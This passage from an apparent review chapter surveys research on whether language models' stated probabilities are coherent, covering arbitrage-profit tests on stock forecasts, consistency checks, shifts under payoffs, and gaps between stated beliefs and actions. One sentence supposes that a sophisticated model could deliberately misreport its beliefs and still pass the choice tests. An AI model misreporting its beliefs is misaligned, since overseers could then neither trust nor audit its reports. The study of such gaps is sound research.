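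A two-player game shows that the trader can make that much. An opponent picks a coherent set q, and the trader then bets to maximize his expected gain according to q. He puts his whole stake on the event where q differs most from the model's answer, and his expected gain equals that difference. The opponent therefore picks the q whose largest difference is smallest, which is the nearest coherent set. By the minimax theorem, the trader can secure the same amount even if he bets first. Since the opponent could then pick whichever case is worst for the trader, this amount is a guaranteed profit.

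An arbitrage profit of zero means that some probability function fits all the answers. As Andrews points out, no other test of the same answers could then reveal a violation of the axioms. This is an advantage over testing only a few rules, because a model's answers might satisfy those rules but violate others.

### Forecasts of stock returns

Researchers applied this method to 15 language models in 2026. They gave each model a stock's last 60 daily returns, each divided by the standard deviation of the 60, and asked about the next day's return. They divided the possible returns into four ranges, from below −1 to 1 and above. Four ranges yield 14 events that are neither impossible nor certain: the four single ranges, the six pairs and the four sets of three. They asked about each event in a separate query, for 100 combinations of a stock and a date. Including further experiments on one model,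 OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, they collected 365,100 answers.

The frontier models in the test included Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, Opus 5, Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna, and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash. Across all 15 models, the average arbitrage profit ranged from 0.002 to 0.199. At the lower end, a model's answers are typically a fifth of a percentage point from a coherent set. The upper end is very poor, not far from the 0.25 that a model would get by answering 0.5 to all 14 questions. A trader could sell that model a bet paying 0.25 on each of the four ranges, collect 0.50 in total and pay out only 0.25.

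More coherent models also tended to be more accurate. The rankings by coherence and by accuracy had a correlation of 0.91, where 1 would mean that they were identical. But coherence and accuracy may be more closely related in this task than usual. A forecaster can count how many of the 60 past returns fell in each range and use those frequencies, which are coherent and probably quite accurate. A model that counts badly will do worse on both measures.

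The example with the two ranges looks like a counting error. Its three probabilities are 24/60, 23/60 and 49/60. The model probably counted 24 returns in one range and 23 in the other, then counted 49 instead of 47 when asked separately about both ranges together. A trader could profit from this, but it would be odd to say that the model had two conflicting opinions about the stock, since it seems to have had one method and made a mistake in applying it.

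Arbitrage profit also varied with how the events in a set were related. In one comparison, each set of eight events contained the four ranges for stock A and four joint events, such as "A falls in the lowest range and B in the highest". In the linked sets, the four joint events covered everything stock B could do while A was in one range, so their probabilities had to add up to the probability of that range. The dispersed sets spread the joint events over all four of A's ranges, so no such sum applied. Arbitrage profit was higher for the linked sets, by 0.00097 on average. A similar comparison with one stock over two days gave a difference of 0.0021.

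These differences are small. The trader had one more equation to exploit, so they don't mean that the model answered the linked questions less sensibly. A low arbitrage profit on a few loosely related events is therefore weak evidence that a model is coherent in general.

### Fourteen questions in one query

When the researchers asked GPT-OSS-120B about all 14 events in a single query, its incoherence almost disappeared. The remaining incoherence was about the size expected from rounding. Asking about an event and its complement together also reduced the arbitrage profit, but asking about two less closely related events together increased it.

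Random variation between answers explains little of the original incoherence. The model gave the same answer all five times for 95 per cent of questions, and averaging the five answers reduced the arbitrage profit only modestly.

Whether the separate answers show incoherence within a context depends on whether the 14 queries count as one context. If each query is its own context, the trader is only exploiting differences between contexts, as he did with the teacher. Every prompt listed all four ranges, so it is hard to argue, as a follower of Clarke might, that the model considers different possibilities when asked about different ranges. A simpler explanation for the improvement is that a model that has to write down all 14 numbers together can count once and then add.

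Andrews proposes that the tester give the model a fixed role for each batch of questions, such as a weather forecaster, and test coherence only within that role, because it isn't clear that probabilities should agree across different roles. If a model gives different probabilities to two differently worded descriptions of the same event, the resulting violations still count against it. By this standard the 14 queries belong in one batch, since the role and the data were the same each time.

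Andrews gives no argument that a change of role makes a difference of opinion legitimate, and someone who believes in stake-invariance might deny it. But the proposal at least requires testers to decide in advance which answers must be consistent with each other.

### Seven irrelevant notes

In another experiment with GPT-OSS-120B, the researchers added a short note from the person requesting the forecast. There were seven versions:

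- the person had coffee that morning;
- they have about 10 per cent of their savings in the company;
- they are scared about what the stock might do;
- they love gambling and taking big risks;
- they feel really optimistic "about this";
- their phone battery is at 70 per cent;
- they know little about forecasting, but their gut says "the probability is around 70%".

The last note and the optimistic one increased arbitrage profit the most. The researchers also report statistically significant increases for the notes about coffee, savings, fear and the phone battery. The worst notes made the model about ten times as incoherent.

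One possible reason is that the same note accompanied every question. "The probability" in the note doesn't refer to a particular event, so the model can apply it to whichever event the question mentions. Optimism "about this" is similarly vague. Suppose a model would otherwise give probabilities of 0.3 to an event and 0.7 to its complement, and the gut feeling moves each answer halfway towards 0.7. The answers become 0.5 and 0.7, which add up to 1.2.

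The researchers calculated the arbitrage profit separately for each note, using only answers given with that note, and compared it with the profit without any note. They therefore measured coherence within each context. To test whether probabilities stayed the same across contexts, they would have had to let a trader bet against answers given with different notes.

A model's arbitrage profit can be zero within each context but positive across contexts. Suppose a model gives each of the four ranges a probability of 0.25 without a note, and gives them 0.10, 0.20, 0.30 and 0.40 when it reads the note about the phone battery. If its other answers are the appropriate sums of these probabilities, its arbitrage profit is zero both times. But a trader who can use both sets of prices can buy a bet paying 1/2 on the last range for 0.125, sell it back for 0.20, and make 0.075. By the same calculation,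 the teacher's arbitrage profit is zero in her office, zero on the radio, and 0.10 across the two.

An increase in arbitrage profit shows that the note changed some of the answers, because identical answers would have produced the same profit. It doesn't show how much the answers changed. Measuring that requires directly comparing answers to the same question. One such measure is belief distortion error, the average change in a model's stated probability when a tester adds payoffs and holds the evidence fixed.

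### Consistency checks on real forecasts

Researchers used a trader's profit to grade language models before the stock experiment. In 2023, Lukas Fluri, Daniel Paleka and Florian Tramèr showed that GPT-4 gave inconsistent answers to simple forecasting questions, such as questions about an event and its negation. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, extended these tests to ten logical rules. They took questions from prediction markets and news articles, generated related questions automatically, and asked the model each one separately. One rule is that the probability of P multiplied by the probability of Q given P should equal the probability of "P and Q".

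Their trader deals with a market maker whose prices move against him as he bets. That limits his profit, so there is no need to limit his total stake. If the model gives p to a claim and q to its negation, his best guaranteed profit is

−2 log(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q))

For answers of 0.5 and 0.6, this is about 0.01. For 0.89 and 0.01, it is about 0.057, nearly six times as much. Yet the sum of each pair differs from 1 by 0.1, and both pairs would have an arbitrage profit of 0.05 on Andrews's measure. Paleka and colleagues want this difference because an error of a few percentage points matters more near 0 or 1. For example, a claim with a probability of 0.11 is eleven times as likely as one with a probability of 0.01.

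They counted a set of answers as a failure if it was at least as bad as 0.5 and 0.6. OpenAI's o1-mini, an early reasoning model, failed 58 per cent of the negation checks on the prediction-market questions and 56 per cent of the checks that asked the same question in different words. Newer models may do much better, but these were ordinary forecasting questions, not puzzles designed to trip up a model.

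Paleka and colleagues hoped that consistency could be an early sign of accuracy for questions whose answers won't be known for years. More consistent forecasters tended to have better Brier scores. On the prediction-market questions, the correlation was 0.92 for the rule about P and Q, but 0.62 for all ten rules combined. On the news questions, the correlation for all ten rules combined was 0.49, and forecasters that were more consistent on negation tended to be less accurate.

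Some of this correlation reflects general ability. Scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, correlated with forecasting accuracy at 0.55 and 0.38 on the same two sets of questions, so the combined consistency score was only slightly more informative about accuracy. The rule about P and Q looks more promising, but it was the best of ten rules tried on a small number of forecasters.

### Newer models

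In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) tests more recent models on the law of total probability. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.7 to a news source being careful. It assigns a claim from that source a probability of 0.8 if the source is careful and 0.4 if it isn't. It should then assign the claim an overall probability of 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.4, or 0.68. Potash asks for each of these probabilities in a separate query and compares the model's overall probability with the one calculated from its other answers.

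The comparison uses log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), so that small changes near 0 and 1 count for more. If the model's direct answer were 0.75 instead of 0.68, the gap would be about 0.34. The figures aren't comparable with those from the stock experiment, because they measure the gap between two answers rather than a trader's profit.

Potash also repeated some questions in three wordings to distinguish persistent gaps from intermittent ones. The last column below gives the average distance between the model's direct answer and the true probability, which Potash could calculate exactly.

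| Model | Average gap | Persistent gap | Average error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.34 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.38 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.27 | 0.37 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.47 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.73 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.41 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.50 |

(The persistent gap can be larger than the average gap because it gives more weight to large discrepancies and comes from a different selection of questions.)

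The direct answers of the two best models differed from the calculated ones by less than two percentage points on average. Each model had only 90 comparisons, and the difference between those two models wasn't significant. The persistent gap was clearly above zero for GPT-6.1 Sol, DeepSeek, Gemini and Haiku.

GLM and Gemini have the same average gap, but most of GLM's comes from answers that shift with the wording. Averaging several answers would therefore reduce GLM's gap more than Gemini's, much of which would remain. GLM's main problem is closer to a failure of constancy across contexts. But Potash's estimate of the effect of wording may include some random variation that would occur even if the wording stayed the same.

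For every model, questions with larger gaps also had larger errors, with correlations between 0.40 and 0.62. Some correlation is inevitable, because if the direct answer and the calculated one disagree, at least one must be wrong. The gap is still a useful warning of error, even when nobody knows the true answer.

### Consistent forecasts that are no better

A model's probabilities can be perfectly coherent and still carry no information about the outcome. In the stock experiment, a model that ignored the 60 past returns and gave each range a probability of 1/4, each pair 1/2 and each set of three 3/4 would have an arbitrage profit of zero. *Beyond Calibration* (2026), a test of a model that chooses among fixed labels, gives a similar example with three labels, in which a model passes every check by giving each label 1/3 and each complement 2/3. A limited set of checks is even easier to pass.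 Paleka and colleagues note that a forecaster that always answers 50 per cent satisfies their rules for negation, rewording and expected evidence.

They also tried to make a forecaster more accurate by making it more consistent. Their system asked GPT-4o mini several related questions, worked out the trader's best bets, and replaced the model's answers with the ones the trader would have preferred. This improved consistency on the rules the system used, but it didn't reliably improve consistency on other rules or make the forecasts more accurate.

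Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, had more success by using the reasoning behind the forecasts. They trained a language model to read GPT-5.1's reasoning for a group of related forecasts and revise the forecasts together. Inconsistency fell by 82 to 90 per cent, depending on the rule, and the Brier score improved by 9.3 per cent. Without the reasoning, the Brier score improved by only 2.7 per cent.

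Other methods removed every inconsistency that Yuan and colleagues measured, but none improved accuracy as much. Projecting the forecasts onto the set of consistent ones improved the Brier score by 2.8 per cent. A language model without the special training also made the forecasts fully consistent, but worsened the Brier score by 4 per cent.

This is consistent with the accuracy argument, which says that for any incoherent set of credences, some coherent set is more accurate whatever happens, because that result is about the total error over all the claims. If the weather agent changes her credences in "rain" and "no rain" from 0.6 and 0.5 to 0.55 and 0.45 and it rains, her squared error on "rain" rises from 0.16 to 0.2025, while her error on "no rain" falls from 0.25 to 0.2025. Someone who scored only her forecast of rain would think she had got worse. Yuan and colleagues likewise measured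 accuracy on the original questions and not on the related ones they had generated, so a correction could reduce the total error without improving the accuracy they measured.

Training a model to be accurate can also make it more consistent as a side effect. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) describes a small model that was trained to forecast real events and tested with the questions and rules that Paleka and colleagues published. After training, the trader's profit was 15 per cent lower overall, although the model was less consistent on negation.

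### Stated probabilities and beliefs

None of these experiments required a model to bet. The researchers calculated what a trader could make by assuming that the model would be willing to trade at its stated probabilities. Pettigrew and the case of the Zen monk give reasons to doubt the same assumption about people. Like Schick's agent, a model might turn down a losing pair of bets if someone offered them together.

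Andrews describes work by Yamin and colleagues, who asked models for probability estimates in decision tasks and found that these estimates didn't fully explain the models' choices. If a model's choices don't follow from its stated probabilities, a high arbitrage profit still shows that its forecasts are inconsistent with each other, which matters to anyone who relies on them. But we would have to look at the bets the model accepts to find out whether a trader could take its money.

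## Whether language models' stated probabilities move with the stakes

In standard decision theory, the cost of a mistake affects how probable something must be before it is worth acting on, but not how probable it is. Suppose a university adviser has to decide whether to offer a struggling student extra support. If she offers it to a student who would have stayed anyway (a false positive), she wastes 100. If she holds back and the student drops out (a false negative), the loss is 1,000. Let p be her probability that the student will drop out. Offering support has an expected cost of (1 − p) × 100, and holding back has an expected cost of p × 1,000. The two are equal when p is 100/1,100, or 0.091. In general, she should act when

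p ≥ false-positive cost / (false-positive cost + false-negative cost)

If both mistakes cost 100, the threshold is 0.5. A student with a 0.2 probability of dropping out should get support under the first pair of costs but not the second. The adviser's probability is 0.2 in both cases. If she also raised that probability because a dropout would be costly, the cost would affect her decision twice, as it did for Hannah at the bank.

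Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026) use this example in *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers* and test whether small language models follow the rule.

### Adding payoffs to the same evidence

They turned 200 records from 20 public datasets into short descriptions of, for example, a loan applicant, a hospital patient or an industrial machine. For each case, they asked a model five times for the probability of some event, such as a breakdown, without mentioning any decision, and averaged the answers. Then, in a new conversation, they gave the model the same description with a decision and its payoffs, and asked for a probability and a choice.

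Five pairs of costs set thresholds of 0.091, 0.167, 0.5, 0.833 and 0.909. The researchers presented each pair in eight ways. Six described a concrete choice, such as whether to buy insurance, bet with a bookmaker or take a flat fee. The other two gave only the relative size of the costs or rewards. None of the prompts included the threshold. Two repetitions of each combination brought the total to 16,000 prompts.

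A model can go wrong by changing its probability or by choosing an action that doesn't fit the probability it has just given. Suppose that, on the evidence alone, a model gives a student a 0.05 probability of dropping out. If the threshold is 0.091, it should hold back. Here are three ways it might respond once it knows the costs:

| Probability given with the costs | Choice | Change in probability | Does the choice follow from the new probability? |
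| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.05 | support | 0 | no |
| 0.20 | support | 0.15 | yes |
| 0.20 | hold back | 0.15 | no |

In the last row, the model makes both mistakes but still reaches the decision that its original probability called for, so someone who checked only the decision would miss the mistakes.

Belief distortion error is the average size of the change in probability, ignoring its direction. Even a model that took no notice of the payoffs would have a positive error, because its answers vary from one attempt to the next. Yamin and colleagues therefore estimate a noise floor, which is the error they would expect from random variation alone:

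√(2/π) × √(s² + t²/5)

Here s is the standard deviation of the model's answers to a repeated decision prompt, and t is the standard deviation of its answers to a repeated question without payoffs. The 5 is the number of answers to the question without payoffs that the researchers averaged. The first factor, about 0.8, converts a standard deviation into an average absolute difference, assuming the variation is normally distributed. If s and t are both 0.05, the floor is about 0.044.

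They then report the excess error, √(error² − floor²). With that floor, an error of 0.20 leaves an excess of about 0.195. They treat the floor as a reference point and don't claim that subtracting it recovers the exact effect of the payoffs.

### Before and after fine-tuning

The researchers tested three Gemma 4 models and three Qwen3.5 models, each with 2 to 12 billion parameters. They chose small models because many organisations can't send their data to a frontier model or afford to call one for every decision. They note that in earlier tests, frontier models were imperfect but fairly coherent in their decisions.

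When the models gave short answers without reasoning, adding payoffs changed their probabilities by an excess of 0.16 to 0.24. The models also chose an action that contradicted their own stated probability in a quarter to a half of cases. Asking them to reason first cut contradictory choices to between 5 and 8 per cent in the three best models. It did less to stabilise the probabilities, and the excess change still ranged from 0.10 to 0.27 with reasoning or a worked example.

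The researchers then fine-tuned the models, training them further on examples of the desired response. Each example paired the model's own average probability from the evidence alone with the action that followed from it. The training did not include what had really happened in any case, so it could make the models more consistent without making them more accurate.

Fine-tuning on short answers reduced the excess change to between 0.02 and 0.12. Contradictory choices also became less common in every model, but when the payoffs had a structure missing from the training examples, choices were still contradictory in 16 to 43 per cent of cases. An unfamiliar subject hardly affected whether a choice followed from the stated probability, but it made the change in probability two to three times as large. The models seem to have learned two separate skills, neither of which fully carried over to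 new material.

Fine-tuning with reasoning gave the most consistent choices. Three of the models contradicted themselves less than 2 per cent of the time on familiar presentations, but three models did worse on unfamiliar payoff structures than they had with reasoning alone. For two of the larger models, stated probabilities were about as stable with reasoning alone as they were after fine-tuning.

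The rule for acting requires both costs, so the researchers also replaced one or both with an irrelevant sentence. Without fine-tuning, the models giving short answers correctly identified which costs were missing, if any, in 11 to 43 per cent of cases. After fine-tuning on this task, they did so in 85 to 99.7 per cent.

### Other reasons for the change

A belief distortion error of 0.2 doesn't by itself show that a model's probability depends on the stakes. Only the second prompt mentions a decision, so a model that raised its answer by 0.2 whenever it had to make a decision would have that error even if it gave the same probability at all five pairs of costs. Testing whether the size of the costs matters would require comparing the model's answers at different costs.

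Some payoffs are also evidence, as the offer of a large ticket may have been for Hannah. A bookmaker who offers a profit of 1,000 on a stake of 100 will lose money on average if the event's probability is above 0.091, so the offer gives a model that had put the probability at 0.3 a reason to lower its answer. The abstract presentations contain no prices, so if the models' answers changed just as much there, that would suggest the models weren't treating the prices as evidence. If they were, training them to ignore prices could make their forecasts worse where prices are informative.

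*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) describes a test that comes closer to varying the stakes alone. Models could answer a question or abstain, and the penalty for a wrong answer varied. As the penalty rose from 0.1 to 100, neither the models' confidence nor their willingness to answer changed significantly.

The models' confidence stayed constant as the penalty changed, as stake-invariance requires, but they were mistaken to remain equally willing to answer. If a correct answer earns 1 and abstaining earns 0, a model should answer only when its confidence is at least about 0.09 if the penalty for a wrong answer is 0.1, and at least about 0.99 if the penalty is 100. At high penalties, the models did much worse than a strategy that used their stated confidence to decide when to abstain. The constant confidence is compatible with the results from Yamin and colleagues, since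 a model's probability could change when payoffs are introduced but not vary with their size.

### Random variation

A trader can also profit from answers that vary at random. If a model's stated probabilities for one question have a standard deviation of 0.1, two separate answers will differ by about 0.11 on average. If he sees both before trading, he can buy a bet at the lower price and sell it back at the higher one. Even if he has to buy before he sees the next price, he can wait for a higher one by repeatedly opening new conversations, which he couldn't do with a person who updates at random.

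Models differ greatly in how much their answers vary when the same question is repeated. Sun, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes*, asked six models to assess the risk in drone navigation, medical triage and investment tasks, repeating each situation unchanged 30 times. The standard deviation of each model's answers, as a percentage of its average answer, was 0.2 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5, about 6 per cent for GPT-5.2 and 20 per cent for Qwen3-Max. Most of Qwen's variation came from the drone task, where the figure was 52 per cent.

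Random variation and a systematic shift are different faults, but a single pair of answers isn't enough to distinguish them. Averaging 25 independent answers reduces a standard deviation of 0.1 to 0.02, but it leaves a systematic shift of 0.2 unchanged. A model that answers 0.5 or 0.7 at random violates constancy even though its confidence doesn't depend on the stakes.

Earlier in 2026, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, reported figures that help to separate the two. They asked models for the probability that a patient had some condition, sometimes adding that they would score the answer by its squared error. Since that rule favours reporting one's actual credence, the warning gives an honest forecaster no reason to change her answer. These are averages over four medical tasks:

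| Model | Standard deviation of repeated answers | Typical difference between the two prompts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 0.089 | 0.070 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.091 | 0.095 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 0.110 | 0.108 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.097 | 0.218 |

The typical difference is a root mean square. For two independent answers to the same prompt, it would be about 1.4 times the standard deviation. The first three models' differences are below that level, so there is no sign the warning affected them. Random variation would account for about 0.14 of Llama's difference. Subtracting this the same way as the noise floor leaves a shift of roughly 0.17.

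Wording can also affect models' confidence ratings when there is little randomness in their output. *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (2026) set the models' temperature, which controls random variation, to 0 and described the same probabilities in terms of gains or losses. Models rated their confidence higher with the loss wording when the probability was 20, 40 or 60 per cent, but slightly lower when it was 80 per cent.

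### One belief behind many answers

These shifts are changes of belief only if the stated numbers express beliefs. The casino's customer paid 1/3 for a bet on heads although her credence was 1/2, and a model's stated probability might likewise differ from whatever guides its choices.

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, test whether an observer can attribute a degree of belief to a model, as a single hidden number, and use it to predict many kinds of response. They don't try to settle whether models really have beliefs.

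Researchers gave nine models 500 cases in each of three domains: screening patients for kidney disease, identifying the werewolf in a game of hidden roles, and predicting the results of social science experiments. They asked for 16 responses to each case, in separate prompts. Three were probability judgments, given as a number, a range or a point on a scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely". The other 13 were decisions. One was a plain question, such as whether to screen the patient. In the rest, the model had to act if the probability reached a stated threshold, weigh two kinds of error, or accept or decline a bet. These decisions came in sets that implied the same threshold. For example, the right threshold is 20 per cent both when a missed case is four times as bad as a false alarm and when a bet wins 4 points or loses 1.

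Smolin and Wilder assume that each case has a hidden degree of belief z, and that for each decision prompt

log-odds of acting = a + b × log-odds of z

where b is positive, so a higher belief always makes acting more likely. They estimate a and b for each prompt from one set of cases. In new cases, they infer z from the model's probability judgments and use it to predict the decisions, or the other way round.

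For highly capable models, the predictions ranked pairs of cases correctly about 80 to 95 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent for guessing, and explained 60 to 90 per cent of the variance in the responses. Less capable models were much harder to predict. Adding a second hidden number made almost no difference, which suggests that the models weren't using one belief for betting and another for medical decisions. For the best models, a single stated probability had more than 90 per cent of the predictive power of the belief inferred from all the other responses.

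The framing of a decision still affected weaker models. Smolin and Wilder calculated the value of z at which each model was as likely to act as not, and compared it with the threshold in the model's instructions. Weaker models often required a higher probability when the decision was a bet. This might be a kind of risk aversion, which would change a model's price for a bet but not its belief. GPT-5.6 Terra came closest to the instructed thresholds, and the strongest models were mostly free of these framing effects.

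A good fit doesn't by itself show that beliefs stay the same when the stakes change. Suppose a prompt implies a threshold of 0.10, but the model acts only when its inferred belief reaches 0.20. The model may be requiring too much confidence, or its credence may fall from 0.20 to 0.10 when it sees the stakes, after which it applies the threshold correctly. Both explanations predict the same choices, because the term a can account for either one. Huang found the same equivalence between doctors who lower their credences and doctors who raise their standards. The ambiguity matters less for GPT-5.6 Terra, because its thresholds are almost correct, so its beliefs could shift with the stakes only if a second error nearly cancelled the shift.

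Smolin and Wilder also looked at where random variation comes from. They had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 write five separate passages of reasoning about each of 30 cases in every domain, then sampled five probabilities after each passage. About half the variation within a case came from differences between the passages. A model's decisions were also easier to predict from probabilities given after the same passage than from those given after a different one. So some of what looks like noise between conversations is a stable opinion within each conversation. A trader who exploits two such opinions is in much the same position as the trader who dealt with a husband and wife, except that both opinions come from the same trained model.

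### When choices reveal more than the report

In their study of medical tasks, Yamin and colleagues looked for information in a model's choices that was missing from its stated probability. Suppose a model gives two groups of patients a 0.3 probability of heart disease but diagnoses the disease in only one group. If 0.3 includes all the information the model has gathered from the evidence, the disease should be equally common in both groups. If it is more common in the diagnosed group, the model's choices reflect information missing from its stated probability.

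The researchers tested four model setups (GPT-5 at two levels of reasoning, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout) on four tasks, each with 200 patient descriptions. In all 16 combinations of setup and task, they found some connection between the model's choice and the patient's true condition that its stated probability didn't explain. Knowing the choice as well as the probability reduced the error in predicting the condition by about 5 to 6 per cent on average for GPT-5 and DeepSeek, and by 15 per cent for Llama. The reduction varied widely between tasks, and there was none in several combinations.

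They also tested whether higher stated probabilities went with choices that make more sense when the patient is ill. The relationship was clear in nine combinations, weaker or uncertain in six, and violated in one (Llama's diagnoses of fever). Neither test requires assumptions about how bad each kind of error is, so a model can't fail just because it gives false alarms more weight than the researchers do.

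Passing both tests would show only that some nearly rational agent with those beliefs could have behaved the same way. A sophisticated model that deliberately misreported its beliefs might also pass. The tests also don't show that the probabilities are coherent with one another. The researchers checked coherence separately, and the models that did well on the tests of choice didn't necessarily do well on it.

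Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, compare a model's actions with the information inside it. They had gpt-oss-20b, a small OpenAI model, move through a grid where it had to collect a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. They trained classifiers to read its position and other facts from its internal activity, and inferred from its moves how much it valued each position. The belief-action gap is how much less expected value a move has than the best move, according to those estimates.

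Over 3,194 decisions, the average gap between the model's actions and its apparent beliefs was 0.467 when it had to move at once and 0.268 after it had reasoned. The fit improved even though the model's apparent beliefs about its position had become less precise. These numbers need some caution, because the estimated values predicted only 45 per cent of the model's moves after reasoning, compared with the 25 per cent expected from guessing among four directions.

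The model's own reports provide more direct evidence. In three examples, it correctly reported that a wall blocked its way but still moved into it. The researchers also tracked the model's preferred move as it reasoned. That preference changed 682 times, but at least one of the model's six reports about the grid switched between right and wrong in only 14 of those cases. So most changes in the preferred move didn't come from correcting or newly making a factual mistake that the model could report.

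A model's stated confidence can also guide its actions without being accurate. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026), models answered a question and rated their confidence, then chose whether to give the answer to an imaginary user or admit that they didn't know. Their ratings were more closely related to that choice than to whether the answer was right.

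### A changed belief, a changed report or no stable belief

Suppose a model gives a claim a probability of 0.8 when the prompt contains only the evidence and 0.6 when it also mentions payoffs, and repeated trials rule out chance as the reason for the difference. The model might have become less confident. It might have kept the same belief and reported it differently, perhaps because cautious answers are common in text about expensive mistakes. Or it might never have had a stable belief, only a tendency to produce different numbers after different prompts.

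A model's choices can help distinguish these explanations. If the stakes justify acting only at a probability of 0.7 or higher, a model whose probability has fallen to 0.6 should decline to act. A model that acts while stating 0.6 has probably changed only its report. But declining doesn't prove that the belief has changed, because the model might still assign 0.8 and apply an extra margin of safety. One could test this by asking it, in the same conversation, to decide for someone else who has little to lose. If its belief has changed, the lower probability should affect that decision too. If no single probability fits its choices, there is little reason to attribute a stable belief to it.

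The small models that answered without reasoning often contradicted the number in their own response, so a shift in it is weak evidence of a changed belief. The better models followed their stated probabilities much more closely when they reasoned first, so a shift would usually affect what they did. But a model can use a number in a calculation just because it has written it down. Okcu and colleagues found that adding one sentence in favour of the model's second choice usually switched its preferred move, while a neutral sentence did so in only about 10 per cent of cases.

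The case for a stable belief is better for the strongest models that Smolin and Wilder tested, because one number predicts so many of their responses. If such a model's stated probability clearly shifted with the stakes, the shift would be more likely to reflect a change in that number. But Smolin and Wilder asked for probabilities only in prompts without payoffs, so their experiment didn't directly test for such a shift.

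By Ramsey's standard, a model whose odds really change with the stakes has no definite degree of belief in the claim, even if some hidden number predicts its behaviour well. Someone who accepts context-dependent credences can instead say that the model has one belief whose strength varies with context, but she would have to show that the strength varies in a regular way and that the model's choices vary with it.

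## When exploitability is a defect in an AI system

Suppose a prediction market uses a language model to set its prices, and one contract pays $1 if a port reopens by Friday. The model gives the reopening a probability of 0.7 when an order phrases it as a yes-or-no question, but 0.3 when an order phrases it as a statement to mark true or false. The market buys and sells at the model's probability, so a trader can buy the contract for $0.30 with the true-or-false phrasing, sell it for $0.70 with the yes-or-no phrasing, and make $0.40 whether or not the port reopens. This is an arbitrage profit of 0.20 on the linear-program measure that *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) applied to stock forecasts.

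The market plainly has a problem. But in a different setting the same gap could be harmless, or even correct. Before calling it a fault, an auditor should ask:

1. Do the two prompts carry the same evidence?
2. Can one party choose both contexts?
3. Does the stated number drive what the system does?
4. Is the loss large enough to matter?

### The four questions applied to the port

Both orders name the same port and the same day, and we can assume that repeated queries have ruled out chance. The wording can still carry information. A question in Russian about "the port" is more likely to concern a Russian port, and a patient who uses medical vocabulary is more likely to have seen a doctor. The auditor can check the market's records for whether events happened more often when customers asked in one format. If they did, some difference in price may be justified, and by Beddor's principle the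 trader's profit would not show irrationality. Clarke's defence does little to justify the difference, since a move from 0.7 to 0.3 would require newly considered possibilities to take up at least four sevenths of the model's confidence.

The trader's profit is guaranteed only because he can use both formats. Suppose instead that one group of customers can send only yes-or-no orders and another only true-or-false orders. The market still loses $0.40 whenever it buys a contract from the first group and sells one to the second, much as the husband and wife lost money from their shared account. But no single customer can cause this loss at will.

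The third question is what happens to the number after the model produces it. If a separate program averages the answers to both formats before quoting a price, the market trades at 0.5 and the trader makes nothing from this particular strategy, even though the model's answers are still inconsistent.

A fee of $0.05 per trade would reduce the trader's profit to $0.30 per contract. If the market limits each customer to 100 contracts, he makes $30 on the port. That is a trivial amount, but it would add up if a thousand other contracts had the same gap. With the same fee, he would lose money on a gap of 0.08.

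A trader's profit can also be the wrong measure of the harm. Suppose a shipping company uses the model to decide whether to divert a ship, and the model's probability that the port will reopen is 0.7 or 0.3 depending on how a clerk phrases the question. Diverting costs $1,000, and waiting costs $2,000 if the port stays shut. At 0.7, waiting has an expected cost of $600, so the ship should wait. At 0.3, the expected cost is $1,400, so it should divert. If 0.7 is the better estimate, the wrong phrasing wastes $400 on average, although nobody has made a bet. If diverting cost only $200, the ship should divert at either probability, and the gap would not affect the decision.

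So if the answer to the second question is no, the model may still be defective, and the auditor should look for bad decisions instead of trading losses.

### How imitation produces two prices

In *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, Dragonevskiy (2026) offers an explanation of how a well-trained model could end up with prices like these.

Imagine a collection of 1,000 texts by two authors, each of whom wrote half. Author 1 always affirms a claim and author 2 always denies it. Author 1 usually writes formally and author 2 usually writes casually:

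| | Formal | Casual |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Author 1, who affirms the claim | 350 | 150 |
| Author 2, who denies it | 150 | 350 |
| Share of texts that affirm it | 0.7 | 0.3 |

Language models first learn by predicting text. The usual training penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the words that came next. In formal texts, the average penalty is lowest, at about 0.611, when the model gives the claim a probability of 0.7. A model that gave the claim a probability of 0.5 in both styles would average a penalty of about 0.693. Training therefore rewards the model for giving different probabilities in different styles.

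More generally, suppose that author 1 writes formally with probability (1 + ρ)/2 and author 2 with probability (1 − ρ)/2. By Bayes' rule, the probability that author 1 wrote a given formal text is

½ × (1 + ρ)/2 ÷ [½ × (1 + ρ)/2 + ½ × (1 − ρ)/2] = (1 + ρ)/2

For a casual text it is (1 − ρ)/2. A perfect imitator gives the claim these same two probabilities, and a trader who buys one contract in the casual style and sells one in the formal style makes ρ. The table is the case where ρ is 0.4. (The preprint gives the guaranteed profit as ρ, but its own definition limits the total stake to 1, which makes it ρ/2.)

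Like the teacher, the imitator is coherent in each context, with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 in one style and 0.3 and 0.7 in the other. A larger model or more texts of the same kind would not help, because they would only bring its probabilities closer to these numbers.

One objection is that the imitator hasn't made a mistake, because style is evidence about who wrote a text. Dragonevskiy accepts this, but answers that the person asking a question chooses its format freely. A trader who phrases his order formally hasn't made author 1 any more likely to be right.

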